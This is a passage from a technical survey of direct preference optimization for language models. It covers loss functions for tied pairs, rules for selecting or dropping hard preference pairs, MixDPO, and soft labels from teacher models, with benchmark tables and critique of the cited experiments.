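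The theory also suggests that such weights do not help at the start of training. If labels are flipped at random, the guarantee requires the flip rate to exceed the model's average probability for the opposite label. That probability is one half when DPO begins, so lowering a pair's weight then removes more signal than noise. Methods that drop suspicious pairs entirely, for example by their validation loss, have the same timing problem (see "Dropping, ordering or rerouting hard pairs").

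### Giving ties a label of their own

In a true tie, neither response is better, so correcting the label cannot help. Developers usually discard such pairs. For DPO, for example, Meta's Llama 3 team kept only pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces the Bradley-Terry model with either of two older models that include a tie as a third outcome.

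In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a tie when the difference between the responses is too small to notice. The chosen response wins with probability sigmoid(m − a), the rejected one wins with probability sigmoid(−m − a), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good responses tie half the time, which makes a = log 3 in the Rao-Kupper model. The Davidson probabilities then simplify to sigmoid(m/2)² for a win by the chosen response and 2 × sigmoid(m/2) × sigmoid(−m/2) for a tie, as if two annotators voted independently and a split vote counted as a tie.

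The table gives the push on the margin under the resulting losses, DPO-RK and DPO-D.

| Loss and label | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, win | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| DPO-RK, win | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| DPO-RK, tie | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.94 |
| DPO-D, win | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| DPO-D, tie | 0.23 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.38 |

On pairs with a winner, DPO-RK is the margin loss from Llama 2 with a fixed offset of 1.1. On ties, both losses pull the margin back to zero, whereas ordinary DPO must count the pair as a win for one side.

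To test this, Chen and colleagues used a translation model to generate 32 translations of each sentence. They treated the translations with the highest and lowest automatic quality scores as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the data.

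Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse at nearly every distance from the reference model, and kept the policy closer to it. With the same ties added, DPO-RK and DPO-D did about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the reference model.

The losses also reduce overconfidence on ties, which task scores don't measure. At a beta of 0.1, the policy trained only on clear pairs gave held-out ties an average margin near 0 but a standard deviation of 13, so it was often almost certain that one of two equally good responses was better. With DPO-RK, the standard deviation was 1.3. Both losses require someone to identify the ties, as the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators did.

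### Ties made on purpose

A developer can also construct ties to teach the model what to ignore. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, start from a chosen response and change only a feature that should not matter, such as the number of emojis. The original and the altered copy form a tie, and a coin flip decides which one is labelled the winner. Under the ordinary DPO loss, these random labels pull the margin back toward zero on average.

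Adding real ties to ordinary DPO was harmful, but constructed ties can help because their two responses differ only in an unwanted feature. Across many such ties, random labels favour and oppose that feature about equally often, so their effects on it cancel and the rest of the policy changes little.

The model learns nothing from a tie if its margin on that tie is already zero, so Moya and colleagues first train on the ordinary pairs, then measure the margin on every candidate tie and keep those with the largest margins in either direction. They then retrain from the start on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties. A wide margin on a known tie can only be the model's mistake, whereas a high loss on other pairs can have more than one cause.

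They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two artificial tasks and tested it on data where the misleading feature pointed to the wrong answer. In the first task, the model recommended hotels, and seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, correlated with quality in training. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random. Even 300 selected ties gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones. In the second task, safe answers usually had more emojis in training, and accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

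Both tasks let the researchers change a feature without affecting quality. This is much harder to do with length, the bias that matters most in real preference data. Adding five more steps to the short answer about the wine stain might make it more useful or more tedious, in which case the pair would no longer be a tie.

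## Dropping, ordering or rerouting hard pairs

Removing a pair from the data gives it a weight of zero. The theorem on symmetric weights requires every weight to be positive, so it doesn't cover removal, which can change the solution as well as the path training takes to reach it. Researchers disagree about which pairs to remove. One method drops the hardest half of the data and another keeps only the hardest tenth, and both reportedly produced better models.

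### Dropping the hardest half

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some correctly labelled pairs are too difficult for a given model and make it worse. They first checked that difficulty is stable. For each of 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, they recorded the training step after which the pair's margin stayed above 0.4. In 40 DPO runs (four models, each trained on ten random subsets of the data), the models learned the pairs in much the same order.

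Tracking every margin at every step is expensive. Selective DPO, their method, uses validation loss instead, which is the DPO loss on a pair that the model has not trained on:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a DPO model on each.
2. Use each model to compute the loss on the half it did not see.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average each pair's three losses.
4. Drop the pairs with the highest average loss and train a fresh model on the rest, from the lowest loss to the highest.

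The correlation between average loss and the learning step was 0.92 to 0.93. A low validation loss on a pair means that what the model learned from other pairs carries over to it.

The table gives win rates in percent. Selective DPO used the easiest half of UltraFeedback for training, while DPO and WPO used all of it.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
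|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, WPO | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

The gain over DPO is large, but some of it comes from a bias toward longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the 50% share after using a reward model to score earlier runs on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, so the AlpacaEval 2 results are not a fully independent test. They took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper instead of running DPO themselves.

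Dropping hard pairs can also remove useful skills. Mistral scored 40.7 on the GSM8K maths problems before preference training, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the last score to 28.6. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of maths pairs and to the model no longer following an answer format. On three other models, Selective DPO scored only 1 to 6 points below DPO.

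### Too difficult or wrongly labelled?

If most of the hardest pairs are mislabelled, Selective DPO only filters out label noise. To test this, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla-7k, a small, carefully curated dataset, and the model did no better. But flipping every label in a group can help only if more than half of them are wrong. If a quarter are wrong, flipping corrects that quarter and makes the other three quarters wrong. A more selective test, which flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, raised the length-controlled win rate by less than a point.

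The examples Gao and colleagues print suggest that the hard pairs are a mixture of mislabelled pairs and correctly labelled but demanding ones. In the three easiest pairs, the chosen response is plain and correct, while the rejected one is baby talk full of giggles. In two of the three hardest pairs, the chosen response is padded or gushing and the rejected one is short and correct, and Gao and colleagues consider both labels wrong. Pairs around the 60th percentile of difficulty have correct labels but require skill, such as adding an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. Dropping the harder half of the data removes both kinds of hard pair.

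Gao and colleagues also compared model sizes, training Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-7k, sorted from easy to hard. The win rate, judged by a reward model, peaked after 64% of the pairs for the smallest model, 71% for the middle one and 81% for the largest. If wrong labels alone caused the decline, the peak should have come at about the same place for every size, so the shift supports the claim that larger models can learn from harder pairs. But each model had also trained longer by the time it reached the harder pairs, and larger models may take longer to overfit. Training each size on randomly ordered pairs as well would separate the two explanations.

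The difficulty ranking partly transfers between model sizes. A 7B model improved when trained in a 3B model's order of difficulty, though slightly less than with its own order.

### Keeping the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for the opposite choice. They reason that a pair with a small margin has a larger gradient weight than an easy pair, so the model can learn more from it. They use an existing preference-trained model to compute implicit rewards for both responses in every pair, then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap.

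The gradient argument does not quite fit the method. The selecting model was a version of Llama 3 8B, but the training runs used other models. At the first DPO step, a new policy has a margin of 0 on every pair, regardless of the selecting model's margin. Qi and colleagues also use the signed gap, so the most badly misranked pairs come first. The DPO model in Chittepu and colleagues' experiment misranked 29% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs. If the selecting model is about as accurate, the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps are all misranked, and the borderline pairs that the argument describes are not selected.

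Even so, the selected pairs worked better than random ones. The table compares three training sets by the length-controlled win rate of a DPO policy on AlpacaEval 2 and the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B.

| Dataset | Policy: selected 10% | Policy: random 10% | Policy: all pairs | Reward model: selected 10% | Reward model: random 10% | Reward model: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
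| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The selected tenth beat the random tenth in all eight comparisons. For policies, the lead was about one point, which is within the sampling error of a single comparison, but all four policy comparisons favored the selected tenth. For reward models, the lead was 1.3 to 4.0 points.

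Training on all the pairs gave a better reward model than training on the selected tenth on three of the four datasets. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning pairs was 61% with the selected tenth and 84% with all the data. Beating the full data in DPO is weak evidence for the selection method, because the random tenth also did so on Skywork. The full-data run may have trained for too long or at the wrong learning rate.

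Qi and colleagues recommend keeping 10 to 15% of the pairs. In their test on SHP, a dataset of human preferences, accuracy was 62.8% with 5% of the data, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15% and 70.1% with all of it. So 5% is too little, but accuracy differed little among the larger shares. The practical benefit is time, since selection and DPO on Skywork together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for DPO on the full data.

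The selected pairs also have longer responses than average, but length explains only part of the result. Choosing the longest tenth of Skywork gave 73.0% accuracy, and its gain over random selection was about a quarter of the method's.

They cite Gao and colleagues' paper for one of their baselines, SDPO, which did no better than random selection in DPO. But according to the description, SDPO picks pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty. This differs from Gao and colleagues' validation-loss procedure, so the comparison doesn't tell us which of the two methods is better.

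### Combining the rated gap and the margin

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that earlier selection rules contradict each other. Some favour a wide gap according to a reward model, others a narrow margin in the policy, and the same pair can rank high on one rule and low on the other. They combine the two into a measure they call alignment potential:

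alignment potential = |rated gap| − |implicit margin|

The idea comes from the exact solution behind DPO, in which the policy's implicit rewards differ by as much as the true rewards. If a reward model's scores for a pair differ widely and the policy's implicit rewards differ little or not at all, the policy still has something to learn from that pair. DPO's implicit reward is zero before training, so Huang and colleagues use SimPO's version, beta times the average log-probability per token.

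The absolute values matter when the reward model and the policy disagree. In one example, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2, and the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margin gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, which would make the pair look extremely valuable. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of 1.3. The measure therefore avoids pairs on which the two strongly contradict each other, including those where the reward model is right and the policy is wrong.

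Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and Arena-Hard scores by 4.7 points for Llama and 7.1 for Gemma. Selecting by the rated gap or the margin alone also beat random selection, but by less.

A second experiment compares the combined measure with the rated gap alone. The models rewrote existing prompts into new ones and answered them. Each measure was then used to pick 10,000 of the resulting pairs to add to the training data. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, then the Arena-Hard score.

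| Model and loss | Rated gap alone | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 40.0 / 31.4 | 42.8 / 35.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 41.1 / 32.6 | 43.8 / 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 63.3 / 56.0 | 63.9 / 56.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SimPO | 66.8 / 61.0 | 66.9 / 60.9 |

The combined measure helped Llama by 2 to 4 points and made almost no difference to Gemma. Some advantage is expected, because the developer has to tune beta, which sets the balance between the two terms. As beta approaches zero, the ranking depends only on the rated gap, and at very large values it depends only on the margin.

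Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair furthest from its target takes less than half as many updates as picking pairs at random. The proof assumes access to the true rewards and exact preference shares, and that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. It also uses the signed margin, so it does not cover the use of absolute values to screen out contradictions.

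### Do the findings conflict?

Four invented pairs show where the rules differ. Suppose for now that all three use the same model's margin.

| Pair | Rated gap | Model margin | Selective DPO | Smallest reward gap | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and already learned | 5 | 5 | Keep | Drop | Drop (0) |
| Clear but not yet learned | 5 | 0 | Drop | Keep | Keep (5) |
| Near-tie | 0.5 | 0 | Drop | Keep | Drop (0.5) |
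| Model contradicts the label | 5 | −5 | Drop | Keep | Drop (0) |

On this assumption, Selective DPO and the smallest-gap rule make opposite choices every time. In practice, however, they measure the margin with different models. Alignment potential uses the policy before preference training, while Selective DPO uses copies of the policy that have trained on half the data. A pair like the second one could start with a margin of 0 and reach 4 once the model has learned from similar pairs. Selective DPO would then count it as easy and keep it, as alignment potential would.

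The remaining conflict is over near-ties and contradictions, which only the smallest-gap rule keeps. The experiments don't settle it because they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Selective DPO | Smallest reward gap | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplies the margin | Copies of the policy after DPO | A separate model after preference training | The policy before preference training |
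| Pairs kept from UltraFeedback | About 30,000 | About 6,000 | About 24,000, with new responses |
| Main policies | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B |
| Comparison | DPO on all pairs | DPO on a random 10% | SimPO on a random 40% |
| Length-controlled gain | 6.7 to 12.0 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 2.5 to 6.2 |

Selective DPO has the largest gain, but its benchmark table doesn't include a model trained on a random half of the data, so the comparison is not the fairest. Its training curves partly make up for this, because a run in random order has trained on a random half by its midpoint, and the runs on easy pairs did better. The smallest-gap rule was tested against the right control, though its gain was small. This result shows that pairs another model gets wrong can still be useful, but not that they are the best ones to train on.

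A direct test would train the same policy on equal numbers of UltraFeedback pairs chosen by each rule. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports the closest existing experiment, which compared three tiers of 5,000 pairs and found that win rates fell as the rated gap narrowed. This supports keeping wide-gap pairs but is weaker evidence about the model margin. Gao and colleagues found that easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily in their rated gaps, so the two measures select different pairs.

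Wide-gap pairs might also give better results because their chosen responses are better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* partly tests this with two sets of 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical scores, both good in one set and both poor in the other. The length-controlled win rates were 2.7% and 2.9% for Llama and 4.2% and 3.3% for Mistral, so quality alone had little effect. But the test covers only pairs whose chosen response is no better than the rejected one.

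### When both probabilities fall

The paper attributes the poor results of narrow-gap pairs to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 5, the loss improves as much as if the chosen response's had risen by 3 and the rejected one's had stayed the same.

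Similar responses make displacement more likely. Let g(c) and g(r) be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO update moves the parameters in the direction g(c) − g(r), so to a first approximation, and up to a common positive factor, the changes are

change in log policy(chosen) = ‖g(c)‖² − g(c)·g(r)

change in log policy(rejected) = g(c)·g(r) − ‖g(r)‖²

The dot product g(c)·g(r) measures how much raising one response's probability also raises the other's. It is usually small for very different responses, so the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. For similar responses it can exceed ‖g(c)‖², and then lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. The table uses gradients of length 1 and 1.3.

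| Cosine between the gradients | Change for the chosen response | Change for the rejected response | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.61 | −1.30 | +1.91 |
| 0.9 | −0.17 | −0.52 | +0.35 |

In both rows the difference grows, so the loss falls and the training curve looks normal. In the second row, the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not determine whether those responses are good.

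The rated gap between two responses does not always reflect how similar they are in this sense, so a small gap is only a rough guide to which pairs will cause displacement.

### Rerouting near-ties with MixDPO

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* introduces MixDPO, which keeps the near-ties but changes their loss. It sorts the pairs from the widest rating gap to the narrowest and runs ordinary DPO until the gap drops below 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs, it ignores the rejected response and fine-tunes the model on the chosen one, using the average negative log-probability per token. This loss directly raises the chosen response's probability.

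Fine-tuning also makes a wrong label less harmful, because when two responses are equally good, it matters little which one the model imitates. If both are poor, however, the model still learns a poor answer.

The table gives win rates in percent, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
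| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 3.9 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 |

MixDPO leads on AlpacaEval 2, but the claim of consistent improvement fails on Arena-Hard, where the Llama model scored 3.8 points below DPO. The results also count against Selective DPO, which had a higher raw win rate than DPO but not the length-controlled advantage that Gao and colleagues reported. The judge model was different, so this is not an exact replication of their result.

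On GSM8K, Mistral scored 38.5 after MixDPO, 30.5 after DPO and 28.5 after Selective DPO. This result fits Gao and colleagues' earlier suggestion to add a fine-tuning loss to protect mathematical ability.

### Ordering, fine-tuning or routing?

MixDPO combines an easy-to-hard order, extra fine-tuning and a rule for which pairs receive it. Fine-tuning by itself does not explain the gain. Models fine-tuned on all the chosen responses had length-controlled win rates below 3%, and adding a similar fine-tuning term to DPO for every pair lowered Llama's from 9.4% to 4.3%. Sending more pairs to fine-tuning also hurt:

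| Rated gap below which pairs go to fine-tuning | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Preventing displacement doesn't explain the gain well either. The paper tested several remedies for displacement, and all had lower win rates than plain DPO. They included DPOP, which adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model, and CHES, a score for finding and removing the pairs most likely to cause displacement. The training curves for the three tiers show loss, accuracy and margins, but not whether the chosen responses became less probable.

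Sorting examples by difficulty probably helps. Gao and colleagues report that earlier tests of curriculum learning, or training on examples from easy to hard, gave mixed results in preference training. In their own experiments, easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. In the MixDPO experiments, however, sorting the whole dataset worked better than random order.

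The learning rate may reconcile the two results. MixDPO uses a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate during training. If a single schedule covers a dataset sorted from easy to hard and ends at zero, the hardest half of the pairs receives 18% of the summed learning rate, and the last 12%, where the near-ties are, receives 0.3%. Sorting would then have almost the same effect as dropping the near-ties. Comparing the two orders at a constant learning rate would show whether the order itself matters.

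To isolate the effect of the last stage, the researchers ran the same sorted DPO training, followed by DPO on the near-ties, fine-tuning on the chosen responses, or no further training. Fine-tuning gave a higher length-controlled win rate than stopping, but did not change the raw win rate much.

The evidence on routing comes from a test of robustness to noisy ratings, which swapped the hardest 10% of pairs with the next-hardest 10%, so that the hardest pairs went to DPO and the slightly easier ones to fine-tuning. Llama's length-controlled win rate dropped from 14.4% to 8.7%, below that of plain DPO, while its raw win rate stayed high at 30.3%. Routing by the gap in a reward model's scores instead of the original ratings gave a similar pattern (7.1% length-controlled, 28.0% raw), though at a tenth of the learning rate.

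Sorting, or the heavier emphasis on wide-gap pairs that comes with it, therefore seems to produce most of the raw gain, much of it through longer answers. The length-controlled gain appeared only when the near-ties in the original ratings were used for fine-tuning. This suggests that routing matters, but the exchanged groups have similar rated gaps, so a difference of nearly 6 points in results is suspiciously large. The reported standard errors cover the choice of test prompts, not the variation between training runs. Several runs that fine-tune on 7,387 randomly chosen responses after the same DPO stage would show whether the near-ties matter or any brief fine-tuning would produce the same gain.

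## Replacing the label with a teacher's distribution

A soft label replaces the yes-or-no label with a target probability between 0 and 1 that one response is better. Because it records how close each pair is, it does not need the cutoff that MixDPO uses to separate near-ties from clear pairs. The target probability usually comes from a teacher, a model whose scores or probabilities serve as training targets for another model, the student.

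### The gradient of a soft label

Let q be the teacher's probability that the chosen response is better, and p = sigmoid(m) the student's. The loss counts both possible labels in proportion to the teacher's belief in them:

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative of log p with respect to the margin is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p. Weighting these by q and 1 − q gives a push on the margin of q − p. With a hard label, q is 1, so the push is 1 − p. A soft label gives q − p on every update, while hard labels drawn at random from annotators give it only on average.

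The push reaches zero at a margin of log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0 for a near-tie with q = 0.5 and 2.94 for a pair with q = 0.95. If updates from other pairs raise the near-tie's margin to 2, its soft label pushes the margin back down with a strength of 0.38.

Suppose that, in the 1,000-pair batch, the teacher gives the chosen response a probability of 0.95 in the easy pairs, 0.5 in the near-ties and 0.9 in the misranked pairs. The shares below are in the same order.

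| Stage | Margins | Shares with hard labels | Shares with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DPO step | 0 / 0 / 0 | 70 / 20 / 10% | 89 / 0 / 11% |
| Somewhat later | 2 / 0 / −1 | 33 / 39 / 28% | 43 / 0 / 57% |
| Later still | 4 / 0 / −2 | 6 / 50 / 44% | 22 / 0 / 78%, easy pairs reversed |

The near-ties contribute no gradient at any stage. At first most of their share of the gradient goes to the easy pairs, and later it goes to the misranked ones. In the last row the easy pairs' margins exceed 2.94, so their updates shrink them. A student trained on these labels from the start would rarely exceed 2.94 on the easy pairs, and once those pairs settle there, the misranked pairs supply the whole gradient.

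Soft labels can also help distinguish misranked pairs from mislabelled ones. At a margin of −2, the standard loss gives a correctly labelled pair and a mislabelled one the same weight, 0.88. If the teacher gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.9 in the first pair and 0.1 in the second, the weights become 0.78 and −0.02, so the loss barely changes the second pair's margin.

This reweighting needs no separate weight, but it depends on the teacher being calibrated. Because the logistic loss is a proper scoring rule, a fully trained student reproduces the teacher's probabilities even when they are wrong.

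### Linear mixing and geometric averaging

The loss above mixes the losses for the two label orders linearly, as cDPO does with a single q for every pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) mixes the probabilities of the responses instead. It replaces the chosen response's probability with policy(chosen)^q × policy(rejected)^(1 − q), swaps the exponents for the rejected response, and does the same for the reference model. Most of the terms combine, which leaves

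loss = −log sigmoid((2q − 1) × m)

The push is (2q − 1) × sigmoid(−(2q − 1) × m). The table compares it with linear mixing.

| Soft label | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.95, linear | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| q = 0.95, geometric | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| q = 0.7, linear | 0.58 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| q = 0.7, geometric | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| q = 0.5, linear | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
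| q = 0.5, geometric | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of 0, both methods push with a strength of q − 0.5, so their first DPO update is identical at the same beta. After that, linear mixing moves each pair's margin toward its own target and reduces the margin if it overshoots. Geometric averaging has no target for any q above 0.5 and keeps widening the margin, though more slowly for close pairs. It uses the teacher's probability as a weight, which in effect gives each pair its own beta.

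In the paper's experiments, the student was PaLM 2-XS and the teacher was PaLM 2-L, a larger model from the same Google family. The researchers gave the teacher a prompt and two responses, and computed q from its probabilities of answering "(1)" or "(2)", averaged over both orders of the responses. They rounded the same q to get the hard labels for ordinary DPO, so the teacher was the same throughout. Because q was nearly always above 0.95 on the original pairs, they also generated new responses to compare with the original winners. The table gives win rates in percent against PaLM 2-L's own responses. Plasma Plan is a collection of everyday plans, such as the steps for seeing a film.

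| Data | Hard labels | Linear mixing | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Plan, fewer confident labels | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |
| Plasma Plan, no labels above 0.8 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

Linear mixing, which should recover the true preference shares, did worse than hard labels on five of the six datasets. The gap was 16 points when none of the teacher's labels were confident. Geometric averaging did better than hard labels on all six, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. PaLM 2-L was also the judge, so these scores favor students that match its preferences.

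The paper attributes the failure of linear mixing to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. It illustrates this with a toy problem with 100 possible actions, where the training data cluster around two actions, one of them in a region of low reward. Linear mixing fitted the data accurately, but its most probable action stayed in the low-reward cluster. DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to the region of high reward. The language models in the experiments always output their most probable next token, so the peak of the distribution determines what they generate.

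The language models showed the same pattern. On held-out pairs like those in training, all the methods predicted the teacher's labels well. On pairs comparing PaLM 2-L with GPT-4, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6%. Linear mixing had the best average accuracy but produced the worst plans.

This is weaker evidence against accurate preferences than it looks. At a given beta, the optimal policy under the RLHF objective combines the reference distribution with accurate rewards. If that policy's most probable answer is poor, a smaller beta could also change which answer is most probable, and hard labels have a similar effect because they exaggerate the rewards. The paper's sweep of beta on Plasma Plan compares ordinary DPO, which did best at 0.1, with geometric averaging, which did best at 0.3. Extending a sweep for linear mixing below 0.1 would show whether the linear mixing targets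 were wrong or merely too close to the reference.

The paper's version of IPO gives clearer evidence for weighting, because geometric averaging multiplies the squared loss by (2q − 1)² and leaves the target margin unchanged. It beat ordinary IPO on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 6.9 points. Giving near-ties less weight therefore seems to help even when clear pairs keep the same target margin.

### Matching a reward model's scores

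A teacher can also supply scores instead of probabilities. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train a reward model on the preference data and then train the policy to reproduce the differences between its scores:

loss = ([r(A) − r(B)] − m)²

Here m is the DPO margin of A over B. The loss does not use the recorded label, so the method also works on unlabelled pairs. The reward model can score the whole dataset once before training, and it can be larger than the policy.

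DPO sets no finite target for a pair with a single label. Fisch and colleagues show that, if each response appears in only one pair and the policy can adjust each probability separately, DPO's loss can reach its minimum even when the policy puts nearly all its probability on responses that nobody compared. Distilling from a reward model rules this out because the model's scores are always finite. If the pairs cover every prompt and response, the policy that minimizes the distillation loss also solves the RLHF problem for that reward model.

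Squared error and the logistic loss with a soft label have the same target when q = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), but they weight errors differently. Suppose a near-tie has a target of 0 and a margin of −2, and a clear pair has a target of 6 and a margin of 4, so both margins are 2 too low. Squared error pushes both equally hard. The logistic loss pushes the near-tie about 25 times as hard, because the clear pair's margins of 4 and 6 correspond to nearly equal probabilities, 98.2% and 99.8%. Squared error therefore depends more on the exact size of wide reward gaps. A reward model trained on yes-or-no labels is least reliable about those sizes, since its own loss hardly changes once a gap is wide.

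To guard against a bad reward model, Fisch and colleagues use several:

loss = min over reward models of (distillation loss) + gamma × KL(reference, policy)

In each batch, training uses only the reward model that the policy already matches best. The second term penalizes the policy for giving little probability to responses that the reference model often generates. In theory, the combination maximizes the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference model across all the reward models.

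They tested both versions on Reddit summaries, deliberately introducing a length bias. An "oracle" reward model relabelled the data and later scored the policies, so the true preference was known. It scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets with different amounts of length bias.

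When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distilled policy scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally best. When it won more than 60% of the time, the single reward model did best. That reward model started from the same PaLM 2-XS as the policy and learned from the same biased pairs, so a stronger teacher can't explain its advantage. But the experiments didn't include DPO on hard labels from that reward model, so the gain might come from relabelling the pairs rather than from soft targets.

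The advantage almost disappears without an added bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. The single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

### Overconfident and biased teachers

The ensemble's success depended on how the researchers built it. When the policy trained on data that favoured short summaries, the reward model it matched best was often one with the opposite bias. The researchers knew that length was the problem, so they had deliberately included reward models with different length biases. An ensemble made from different stages of one reward model's training brought no gain.

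A teacher's bias is more harmful than noise because it shifts the targets in the same direction in every pair. In the red-wine example, 52% of annotators preferred the long answer, so the correct margin is 0.08. A teacher that favours detail might give the long answer 90%, which sets the target margin at 2.2. Individual votes would mostly cancel over many such pairs, but this teacher's errors add up, and the student learns to write long answers.

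If an overconfident teacher doubles every score gap, tuning beta can correct the error. A developer could also collect several human votes on a sample of pairs and divide the teacher's gaps by a constant chosen to match the votes. If the teacher gives 98% to a response that 80% of people prefer, the constant is 2.8. Neither remedy works when the teacher is overconfident specifically about near-ties. If it arbitrarily gives one response in each near-tie 90%, the training signal from those pairs has a strength of 0.4 at the first step, almost as strong as with yes-or-no labels.

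Language models used as judges seem prone to overconfidence. PaLM 2-L gave almost all the original Reddit and Anthropic pairs a q above 0.95. If people disagree about those pairs as often as they do on the older human-labelled test sets, these probabilities are far too extreme. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses removes one source of false confidence. If a judge gives 95% to whichever response comes first, the average is q = 0.5, which correctly marks the pair as undecided.

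### Putting the teacher inside the margin

Some methods keep the yes-or-no label and use the teacher to shift the margin. In DPO-based distillation, the teacher writes the chosen response and the student writes the rejected one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, add the teacher's probabilities for both texts. They start from the RLHF objective with two penalties, one for moving away from the reference model (strength b1) and one for moving away from the teacher (strength b2). The implicit reward of a response becomes

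(b1 + b2) × log policy − b1 × log reference − b2 × log teacher
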